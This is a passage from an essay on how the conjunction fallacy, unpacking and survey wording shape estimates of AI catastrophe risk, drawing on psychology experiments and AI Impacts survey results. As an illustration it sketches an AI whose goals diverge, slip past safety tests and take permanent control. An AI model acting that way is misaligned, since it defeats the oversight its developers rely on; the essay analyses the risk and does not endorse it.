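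Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. When the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did, even though this version excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise an estimate when it explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted.

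This last condition may explain why the oil question showed a smaller effect than the one about Poland, because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil consumption will probably think of high prices without help. The condition also suggests that AI specialists, who already know the usual causes in catastrophe scenarios, may react less than newcomers to a story that spells them out, though nobody has tested this.

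Tversky and Kahneman think people more naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are. Suppose a forecaster gives a Soviet invasion of Poland a 1% chance, and a breakdown in relations a 20% chance if the invasion happens. The probability of both is 0.2%, but the 20% comes to mind first and raises the forecaster's estimate. This resembles Koehler's account of the explanation effect, in which people temporarily assume that something is true and then don't fully discount the assumption.

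The health survey offers some evidence for this pull. Students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one. The students who erred gave a clearly lower figure, so they had not simply answered the easier question by mistake, but their figure was still far too high for the question they had been asked.

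Researchers still disagree about which details have this effect. Many explanations require the added detail to be probable in itself. Katya Tentori and her collaborators argue that the effect depends on how strongly the background information supports the detail, but *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) argues that the details in their experiments were also more relevant to the conversation. Either explanation would fit a good AI scenario, in which the early steps make the later ones seem natural.

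### Whether "probable" means probable

The best-known conjunction error concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that many people who give this answer are not reasoning badly. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible, believable or supported by the evidence. Listeners also expect a speaker to say only what is relevant, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. So they interpret "probable" in a way that makes the description relevant, such as "plausible", and the feminist bank teller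 is the more plausible character.

Researchers asked 18 students in Munich to explain "probability" in the Linda problem to an imaginary person whose German was poor. The German word is ambiguous in the same way as the English one. Of the students' 39 explanations, only seven were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Fifteen students had made the conjunction error, and 12 of those gave no mathematical explanation. In another experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each category, which gave the description a purpose before they were asked about probability. The error rate was 59% in this group and 88% among students who answered only the question about probability.

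Asking how many people fit a description made a bigger difference. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students made the error in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. When the researchers kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, Linda, fitted each description, 16 of 24 students made the error. Part of the usual gap between the two kinds of question arises because people make fewer errors when they write down numbers than when they rank options.

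Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking about frequencies reduces the error. In their health survey, 65% of students made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Tversky and Kahneman think counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it mainly removes an ambiguous word.

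The ambiguity explains some of the answers about Linda well, but it explains the forecasts less well. The forecasters had no character sketch to make relevant, and they chose among percentages, some as small as a tenth of a percent. Professionals seem unlikely to have used such a scale to express how good a story was.

Frequency questions also help much less when people see only one version. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many of the roughly 2,000 words in four pages of a novel would be seven-letter words ending in "-ing", and how many would be seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word that fits the first pattern also fits the second. People who saw only one pattern gave average estimates of 425 for "-ing" and 212 for "n". People who saw both gave average estimates of 282 for "-ing" and 457 for "n", though about a quarter of them still gave the higher estimate for "-ing".

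Hertwig and Gigerenzer take this as a reason to be very cautious about comparing groups who answered different questions. The same problem can affect estimates of AI risk, because people who read a scenario or answer a survey seldom see the broader and narrower events side by side. This may be partly why AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a higher median answer to a narrower question about extinction than to a broader one.

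A frequency question about AI catastrophe would also be artificial. A survey could ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI causes a catastrophe, but nobody can sample those futures as a pollster can sample women or hospital patients. The question might still help respondents notice that the futures that fit a detailed scenario are a subset of those that fit a less detailed one.

### The joint experiments and their replication

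Hertwig and Kahneman tested their disagreement together, with Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes three experiments in which separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig suspected that some people had taken "bank tellers and feminists" to include people who were only one or the other, just as "friends and colleagues" invited to a party don't have to be both. He expected the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the error, while Kahneman expected the error to remain.

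The experiments also differed in how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, people estimated alongside the main one. The last row of the table comes from a much larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

| Experiment | Unrelated categories | Bank tellers | "and feminists" | "and are feminists" |
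|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In the first and third experiments, both phrases produced the error, as Kahneman had predicted. In the second, Hertwig's phrase removed it, which Kahneman had not expected. He later suggested that comparing several categories encourages people to picture a typical feminist bank teller, while seeing only one leaves them free to think about the wording.

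Hertwig pointed out that the estimates for plain bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3 between the second and third experiments, while those for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly changed. The error had returned because the broad category seemed rarer.

The replication had 1,032 participants and most resembled the second experiment, because it also left out the unrelated categories. But both phrases produced the error, with no detectable difference between them. This counts against the idea that people misread "and". It also makes the second experiment's unusual result look more like chance than an effect of leaving out those categories.

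The replication was less successful with James, a rebellious artist's son who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans, and that 15.2 or 15.6, depending on the phrase, were both Republicans and artists. His description had not reliably produced the error in 2001 either. The conjunction error is real, but it depends on the story, so we can't assume that every detail added to an AI scenario will raise people's estimates.

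More recent research avoids the word "probable" by using a game. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes experiments in which people predict whether a single player or a team of two will win by drawing blue chips. The single player might have two blue chips in a bag of ten, a 20% chance of winning. One team member also has two blue chips in ten, the other has eight, and both must draw blue, so the team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Marshall and Meins cite Fisk and Slattery (2005), who found that 29% of adults chose the team in this situation. In Marshall and Meins's own three studies, adults who made this error more often also tended to make more errors about people's characters. This link suggests that misunderstanding the word "probable" does not fully explain the errors.

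The error is easier to prevent than the early results suggest. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that fewer people made the error when they had a small financial incentive, and far fewer when they could consult one or two others. Marshall and Meins found that thinking aloud reduced errors in judgments about character but not in the chip game. Someone who reads an AI scenario alone, with nothing riding on their answer, has none of these aids.

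### Five likely steps

Suppose a reader gives each step in the following story an 80% chance, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Probability that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| A company builds an AI system that surpasses people at most work | 80% |
| The system's goals differ from those of its developers | 64% |
| Safety tests fail to reveal the difference | 51% |
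| The company lets the system run important infrastructure | 41% |
| The system takes permanent control and nobody can stop it | 33% |

The whole five-step story has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33%. But each step seems likely when the reader reaches it, and the steps fit together well, so the reader may think the whole story is about 80% likely. Adding a sixth step at 80% would lower the probability to about 26%, but might make the story more convincing if it explained why the safety tests failed.

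The simple rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), would not catch this mistake, because an estimate of 80% for the whole story is no higher than the 80% for its first step. The estimate is wrong because it ignores the chance that a later step fails, which the reader sees only by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Tversky and Kahneman cite several earlier studies in which people generally overestimated the probability of combined events in this way, although none of them involved AI. Multiplying has its own problems in real estimates of AI risk, including how to choose the steps.

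### A story and its outcome

The 33% is the probability of one story, not of AI catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the five figures must give AI catastrophe at least 33%, because the story is one way for it to happen. The system might also take control without running any infrastructure, or people might use AI to make a weapon that kills a large part of humanity. If catastrophe has a 10% chance when the original story doesn't happen, the total is about 39%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe only if every route to catastrophe includes all of those steps.

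A very specific scenario can be far less likely than the outcome it leads to. A person who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance can, without contradiction, give a one-in-a-million chance to a story that specifies the company, the month and the weapon. A critic who calls that story very improbable is right, but has given no reason to lower the 5%. That would require showing that all the routes to catastrophe, taken together, are less likely than they seemed, for example because they all depend on a step that probably can't happen.

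Detailed stories can even lead people to underestimate an outcome. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probabilities through scenarios favours outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Suppose a plan needs all 20 of its independent parts to work, and each has a 3% chance of failing. Any particular account of what goes wrong will seem far-fetched, but the plan has a 46% chance of failing.

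People disagree about whether AI catastrophe is more like a plan that must succeed at every step or like the failure of such a plan. Those who think an AI system would have to overcome a long series of obstacles take the first view, and should worry that a smooth story makes it easy to overlook how many steps there are. Those who think humanity will stay in control only if many safeguards all work take the second view, and should worry that each story of failure seems too unlikely to take seriously.

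Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. A sceptic who asks exactly how an AI system could kill billions of people is asking for such a scenario. Any specific answer will almost certainly be wrong in its details, but it may still reveal a workable route the sceptic overlooked.

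## How listing separate pathways raises the total

A scenario usually follows one route to catastrophe, but writers on AI risk often list several, such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Psychologists use "unpacking" to mean replacing a general description of an event with a list of the ways it could happen. The list covers the same event, so it should change an estimate only if the reader learns something new from it. In many experiments unpacking has raised estimates anyway, and in some it has lowered them.

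### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

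P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Support can come from data, such as a city's homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles a typical engineer.

The theory's main claim is about what happens to support when a general description becomes a list. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of homicide (H), which divides into homicide by an acquaintance (Ha) and homicide by a stranger (Hs):

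s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

People give "homicide" no more support than a list of its two kinds, and they give that list no more support than the two kinds receive in total when considered one at a time. Tversky and Koehler originally treated the support for the list and the total for the separate kinds as equal, but in 1997 Rottenstreich and Tversky allowed the list to have less.

Suppose a forecaster assigns support of 1 to an AI catastrophe and 19 to no catastrophe, which gives an estimate of 1/20, or 5%. Someone then lists three pathways to catastrophe, and the forecaster assigns each one support of 0.8. If the support adds up fully, the total for catastrophe is 2.4, and the estimate becomes 2.4/21.4, or about 11%. The estimate has more than doubled, although the forecaster has received no new evidence. If the forecaster assigns the whole list less support than its parts get separately,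 the estimate rises less. With support of 1.8, for example, it would be about 9%.

Listing several ways people could prevent a catastrophe has the opposite effect. If the list doubles the support for no catastrophe to 38, the estimate falls from 11% to about 6%. An estimate can therefore depend on which side has the longer list.

The total can rise further when people judge each pathway in a separate question. The alternative is then "anything other than this pathway", which covers the other two pathways and a future with no catastrophe. These have a combined support of 20.6, but people tend to discount unnamed possibilities. If they count only half of that support, each pathway gets 0.8/(0.8 + 10.3), or about 7%, and the three add up to about 22%. Psychologists use the term subadditivity for this tendency to give a whole event a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities given to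 its parts when judged separately.

Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford that each of several students was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course that each student had taken. The participants judged the probability of each major in separate questions. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but 108 of the participants gave probabilities that added up to more, a pattern called subadditivity.

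The probabilities people gave to a student's possible majors added up to more when the student's course was statistics or Western civilisation, which fit most social sciences, than when it was physics or French literature. Evidence that fits every major equally well shouldn't raise all their probabilities, since the student has only one major. Koehler and colleagues explain that people examine the alternatives less carefully when the major in question has a lot of support. News of a more capable AI model might similarly make a machine takeover and an age of plenty both seem more likely to people who consider them separately, even if the two can't both happen.

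### A car that won't start

The best-known evidence, which predates the theory, comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which studied diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how some students saw such a diagram for a car that fails to start, with six branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw a version with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they saw.

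If students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved the failures on those branches into "all other problems". The last column shows what that category should have received, based on the estimates of people who saw the full diagram.

| Who answered | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
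| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But the figures suggest that expertise reduced the error more than this implies. When the same three branches were missing, the students moved about 16% of the share they should have, and the mechanics about 41%. The comparison is rough because there were so few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

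These answers are shares of failures that have already happened, so they don't show directly how a list affects the probability of failure. In a second study that did measure this, people who saw a diagram with missing branches judged it less likely overall that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full diagram did.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important, while adding detail to the branches had only small effects. In a list of AI risks, splitting loss of control into sudden and gradual takeover might therefore increase its apparent importance more than describing it in greater detail would.

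Some of the students' answers may have been reasonable. Those who saw the shortened diagram read in the instructions that it showed three "major deficiencies", so if they trusted the instructions, they had reason to think the other causes were minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others: that people fail to think of the missing causes, and that they are unsure which causes belong in which category. A reader may likewise assume that an expert's list of AI risks includes everything important. This is sensible if the expert is reliable, but it means that leaving out a pathway can lower the reader's estimate.

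### Physicians and political experts

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern in a survey of 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. The physicians read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right part of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others also gave probabilities for three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave an average total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

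Another 52 physicians, in Tel Aviv, read about a man of 67 who had had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the total should be 100%. No physician could have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the excess. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that the one they were judging was likely.

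When there were only two possible outcomes, the error disappeared. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, at 78% on average, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die, at 21%. These add up to 99%, but the total would have been well over 100% if people overestimated whatever a question asked about. People seem to overestimate a named possibility when its alternatives are vague. This fits the word-association experiment by Koriat and colleagues, where each answer the students judged had many unnamed alternatives.

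A question that asks only whether AI will cause a catastrophe should be less prone to this error than a question about one pathway, because it has two clear answers, yes and no. Listing pathways in the question can still raise people's estimates.

Listing more possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a patient with a fever and headache. All the students read about the same symptoms and were told that many diagnoses were possible. When sinusitis was the only example given, 20% wanted the scan, compared with 32% when the examples also included more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain.

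The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts, whose questions are closer to those about AI because good statistics are rarely available. In the scenario exercises in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts considered possible futures for countries such as Canada, which some people thought might break up, and then worked through scenarios for how those futures could come about. Tetlock had reason to hope that this would make overconfident experts more open to alternatives, but they tended to raise their estimates for many futures at once, including mutually exclusive ones, and their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

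The exercises had more effect on the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many different ideas, than on hedgehogs, who explain most events through one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, when an outcome surprised foxes, they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Foxes' open-mindedness helps them learn from real events, but it may also lead them to give too much weight to imagined ones. A list of scenarios may therefore inflate the estimates of even people with good forecasting records.

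### When a list lowers the estimate

In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples of an event had no effect on its judged probability and listing unusual ones lowered it, which support theory couldn't explain. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

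Sloman and colleagues suggest that people judge a category by the examples they think of, not by the whole category. When they read "a disease", they think of typical diseases, such as cancer or heart disease. When they read a list, they think mostly about the examples on it and neglect "any other disease". Typical examples don't change the estimate because people would have thought of them anyway. Unusual examples replace the typical ones, so the estimate falls if they seem less likely than the typical ones and rises if they seem more likely.

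In the earlier example, the forecaster's support of 1 for catastrophe might come mostly from thinking about AI systems that escape human control. Suppose the forecaster then reads a list of three obscure pathways, each with support of only 0.2. If the forecaster thinks about these instead of the familiar pathway, support for catastrophe falls to 0.6, and the estimate drops from 5% to about 3%. A writer who includes far-fetched examples to show how many things could go wrong may therefore make catastrophe seem less likely.

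The effect of a list also depends on how much people already know. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that listing the ways an event could happen often made it seem less likely, especially when those details were already easy to bring to mind. They argue that a list makes the event harder to think about, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. A list can still raise the estimate if reminding people of possibilities has a stronger effect than the added complexity. AI specialists already know the usual pathways, so a standard list might have little effect on their estimates or even lower them. People new to the subject are more likely to raise theirs.

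Estimates also depend on how varied the examples are. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked Italians how likely various events were, such as a businessman travelling to a European city in the next month. Some descriptions listed similar examples (Warsaw, Budapest, Prague) and others listed varied ones (Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki), but all ended with "or some other European city". Varied examples led to higher estimates. In the largest experiment, which had 494 participants and used different events, the averages were about 66% for varied examples and 60% for similar ones.

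The effect appeared even in a simple lottery. Participants imagined someone who held tickets 51 to 100 in a lottery of 100 tickets, so the chance of winning was clearly one in two. They judged a win more probable when the question mentioned tickets 57, 74 and 89 than when it mentioned 70, 72 and 74, with averages of 3.98 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 6. Participants had already been told which tickets the person held, so the examples could not have reminded them of a forgotten way to win. If the result carries over to AI, listing a pandemic, a cyberattack and a military accident should raise estimates more than listing three kinds of pandemic, as long as the examples are about equally typical and likely.

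Putting a small probability next to each pathway can also lower people's estimate of the total. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, re-examined experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor. In one, people read that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read the separate chances for seven kinds of flea, all around 8%, and on average they judged infection less likely than the others did. Most people's answers were close to 58%, but a minority gave very low answers, which pulled down the average.

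Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked people to explain their answers. They found a large effect among people who didn't mention the 58% and none among those who did. Some had averaged the seven chances instead of adding them. A reader who sees five mutually exclusive pathways to AI catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, could also think the total risk is 2% rather than 10%. Clearly stating the total should prevent much of this arithmetic mistake.

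When people judge each possible outcome separately, their probabilities often add up to more than 100%, but the total can also be too low. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which it fell below 100%. They attribute both kinds of error partly to how people gather supporting evidence.

Showing experts a list of alternatives may do little to reduce their confidence in their first answer. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) asked 194 family physicians in England to diagnose two patients. For one of the patients, the physicians saw a list of about 20 possible diagnoses after giving their own. For both patients, they then received more information and rated how certain they still were of their first diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 10. Certainty fell by 0.99 points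 with the list and 0.72 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. These physicians only had to look at the list for ten seconds, whereas those in Redelmeier's survey had to give each diagnosis a probability. Kourtidis and colleagues also suggest that physicians who found their own diagnosis on the list may have become more confident in it.

### Reminder or added weight

If an expert's estimate rises from 5% to 11% after they read a list of pathways, the rise could be a correction or a bias, as with a single scenario. It could be a correction if the list included a pathway the expert had neglected. For example, someone who has spent years on loss of control may never have thought seriously about engineered pandemics.

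Alternatively, the expert may have already counted every pathway on the list, and seeing each one named made it seem more likely. The Tel Aviv and lottery results show that naming a possibility can raise estimates even when nobody has forgotten it. The abdominal pain case fits this explanation better than it first appears to, because appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that area and few of the physicians given the short list can have overlooked it.

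The extra weight can be justified, however. If people routinely give too little weight to anything described vaguely, the 5% could have been too low even though the expert had thought of every pathway, and the list would correct it. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking for roughly this reason, but they advise physicians to compare possibilities described in similar detail. For AI, this would mean listing the ways a catastrophe could be avoided alongside the ways it could happen, since a list of disasters alone would correct for vagueness only on the side of catastrophe.

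To separate reminders from added weight, researchers would need to know which pathways each expert had in mind at the start. They could ask experts to write down the pathways they had considered, how much of their estimate each one accounted for, and how much they had set aside for pathways they hadn't thought of. They could then randomly assign the experts to different lists. The two explanations predict different results:

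| What the expert sees next | If lists work only as reminders | If lists add weight to known pathways |
|---|---|---|
| The pathways the expert wrote down | No change | The total rises |
| One of those pathways split into two | No change | The total rises, and that pathway gains most |
| A pathway the expert had not written down | The total rises by what the new pathway deserves, less anything already set aside for it | Known pathways on the list also gain |

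Splitting a pathway is the cleanest of these tests because it adds no new route to catastrophe, but the researchers would have to avoid introducing new facts. Dividing "engineered pandemic" into "engineered virus" and "engineered bacterium" adds little information, while describing how someone could make either one might teach the expert something.

Writing down the pathways could itself raise the estimate through the explanation effect, so every group would need to do it, including one that sees no list afterwards. Some experts would also leave out pathways that had influenced their estimates without their noticing. If the list then led them to give such a pathway more weight, it would look as though the list had reminded them of a pathway they hadn't considered.

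None of these comparisons would show whether 5% or 11% was closer to the truth. Redelmeier and colleagues could check the Tel Aviv physicians' estimates for the heart attack patient against published records, and all four average estimates were higher than the recorded rates. In that case, naming a single outcome and leaving the rest vague made experts overestimate it. The result doesn't show that a complete list would have made them overestimate the total.

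## Question wording and scenario descriptions in AI risk surveys

A survey question can supply part of a scenario, for example by naming a cause of catastrophe or describing the AI systems that come before it. Survey designers often randomly assign respondents different versions of a question, which makes their results the closest thing available to an experiment on AI experts. Wording has large effects in these surveys, but several of the largest come from changes that have little to do with scenarios.

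### Extinction from AI and extinction from losing control of it

In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction in several versions, and each respondent saw only one, chosen at random. Every version began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and went on "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version also set a deadline. Grace and colleagues give these results:

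| Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

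Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet the median probability for it was twice the median for extinction from AI overall. Respondents got their version of the question at random, so only the wording or chance can explain the gap. If the survey had included too many worried researchers, the answers to every version would have been similarly higher. Nobody saw both questions, so, as with the Istanbul forecasters, no individual made a visible mistake.

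Grace (2022) found the first result odd and suggested a simple explanation. Different people had answered the two questions, and the median happened to lie near the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so if few of them answer 6%, 7% or 8%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% instead of moving gradually.

In the 2023 survey, according to Grace and colleagues, 47% of those asked the general question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about losing control. Because only the second share is more than half, a difference of about four percentage points was enough to double the median, from 5% for the general question to 10% for the question about losing control.

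But rounding doesn't explain the whole difference. The mean for losing control was higher than the mean for the general question by 3.2 points in 2023 and 4.8 points in 2022. By a standard test on the published figures, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in 2023 in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and a gap as large as the one in 2022 in about eight in a hundred. In both years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points for the general question and 29 for losing control. Given the medians, the top quarter of answers therefore began at 24% or lower for the general question and at 29% or higher for losing control. So the wording probably raised estimates by roughly three points rather than doubling them.

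The version with a deadline is a useful comparison because it also describes a narrower event than the general question. Its mean was 1.8 points lower, as it should be, although chance could easily account for a difference of that size. Both the deadline and the loss of control narrow the event, but only the loss of control explains how it would happen. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's health survey, in which an extra detail misled more people when it could explain the heart attack.

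A conjunction error is only one possible explanation. Researchers who saw the general question may have given too little thought to humans losing control of AI, in which case 16.2% was too low and the other group's answer was closer to what they would believe on reflection. Or some researchers may have misread the narrower question, which mentions "future advanced AI systems" as if they were certain to exist. A hurried reader could take it to ask how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control those systems, and a high answer to that would be reasonable. Asking some researchers both questions side by side would help distinguish these explanations.

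The ambiguity affects how people can use the results. AI Impacts argues that since the median is at least 5% even for the narrower versions, researchers as a group must put the general risk at 5% or more. This follows if the answers are sound, but the same reasoning applied to the question about losing control gives a general risk of at least 10%, twice the median of the researchers who answered the general question directly. Using a narrow question to set a minimum for a broad one assumes that naming the narrow event didn't raise the answers.

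### Naming the good outcomes too

Another comparison from the same survey has a larger gap but has received less attention. Nearly all respondents also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it would exist one day and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the mean probability for the worst outcome was 9%, while the means for the three extinction questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%.

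The 9% is lower than the estimates from the extinction questions, but it should be at least as high, because extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents were also told to assume very capable AI, which should have raised their answers. Support theory could explain the difference, since the five-part question lists four alternatives to disaster and respondents must divide 100% among all five outcomes, whereas the extinction questions describe one outcome and leave the alternatives vague.

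The 2022 survey gives reason for caution about attributing the 2023 gap to question format. Its formats differed in the same way, yet the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 14%, close to the 15.7% for the general extinction question. Some respondents may also have counted permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than extremely bad. If format explains the 2023 gap, it lowered the average by about seven points, roughly twice as much as naming a cause raised it. The median was 5% for both questions, so the gap appears only in the means.

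### Every task or every job

The survey's most striking wording effect concerns dates. Some respondents said when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others said when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues report these combined forecasts for 2023:

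| What machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

The gap between the 50% forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations was 69 years in the 2023 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. They note that the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations didn't. The occupations group also answered other questions first. They forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing job that they expected to be among the last automated.

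In the earlier preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through these examples may have shifted people's expectations. If so, the explanation effect made a dramatic outcome seem further off, because a researcher who has just searched for the job that will be hardest to automate has a specific obstacle to full automation in mind. In test interviews, however, some people seemed to associate jobs but not tasks with physical work, or to think about when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be able to do the work. The survey's results can't separate these explanations because the question versions differed in all these ways at once. Giving a random half of the occupation group the final question without the examples would test the effect of thinking them through.

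Analysts also had to derive these years from respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates no more than 50 years ahead, so a date like 2116 depends partly on how the analysts extended those respondents' curves. This could exaggerate the gap between tasks and occupations but is unlikely to have created it.

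Survey answers can change when a question asks for a year instead of a probability. People who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away on average. The average was 34 years for people who instead gave the probability for each of a series of fixed years. The change in wording added no cause or story, so large wording effects in AI surveys are not always evidence that scenarios inflate estimates.

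### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect appeared among members of the public. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X".

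| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The median estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. Neither version of the question contained a scenario, an argument or any information about AI.

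The answer format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. People may associate percentages with ordinary uncertainties such as elections, and "1 in X" with lotteries, so the format alone could affect what size of answer seems sensible. The examples could also have acted as anchors, and the answer for extinction was close to the example about the newborn. Separating the two effects would take four randomly assigned groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. Another version could use odds with examples only of fairly likely events, such as rolling a five.

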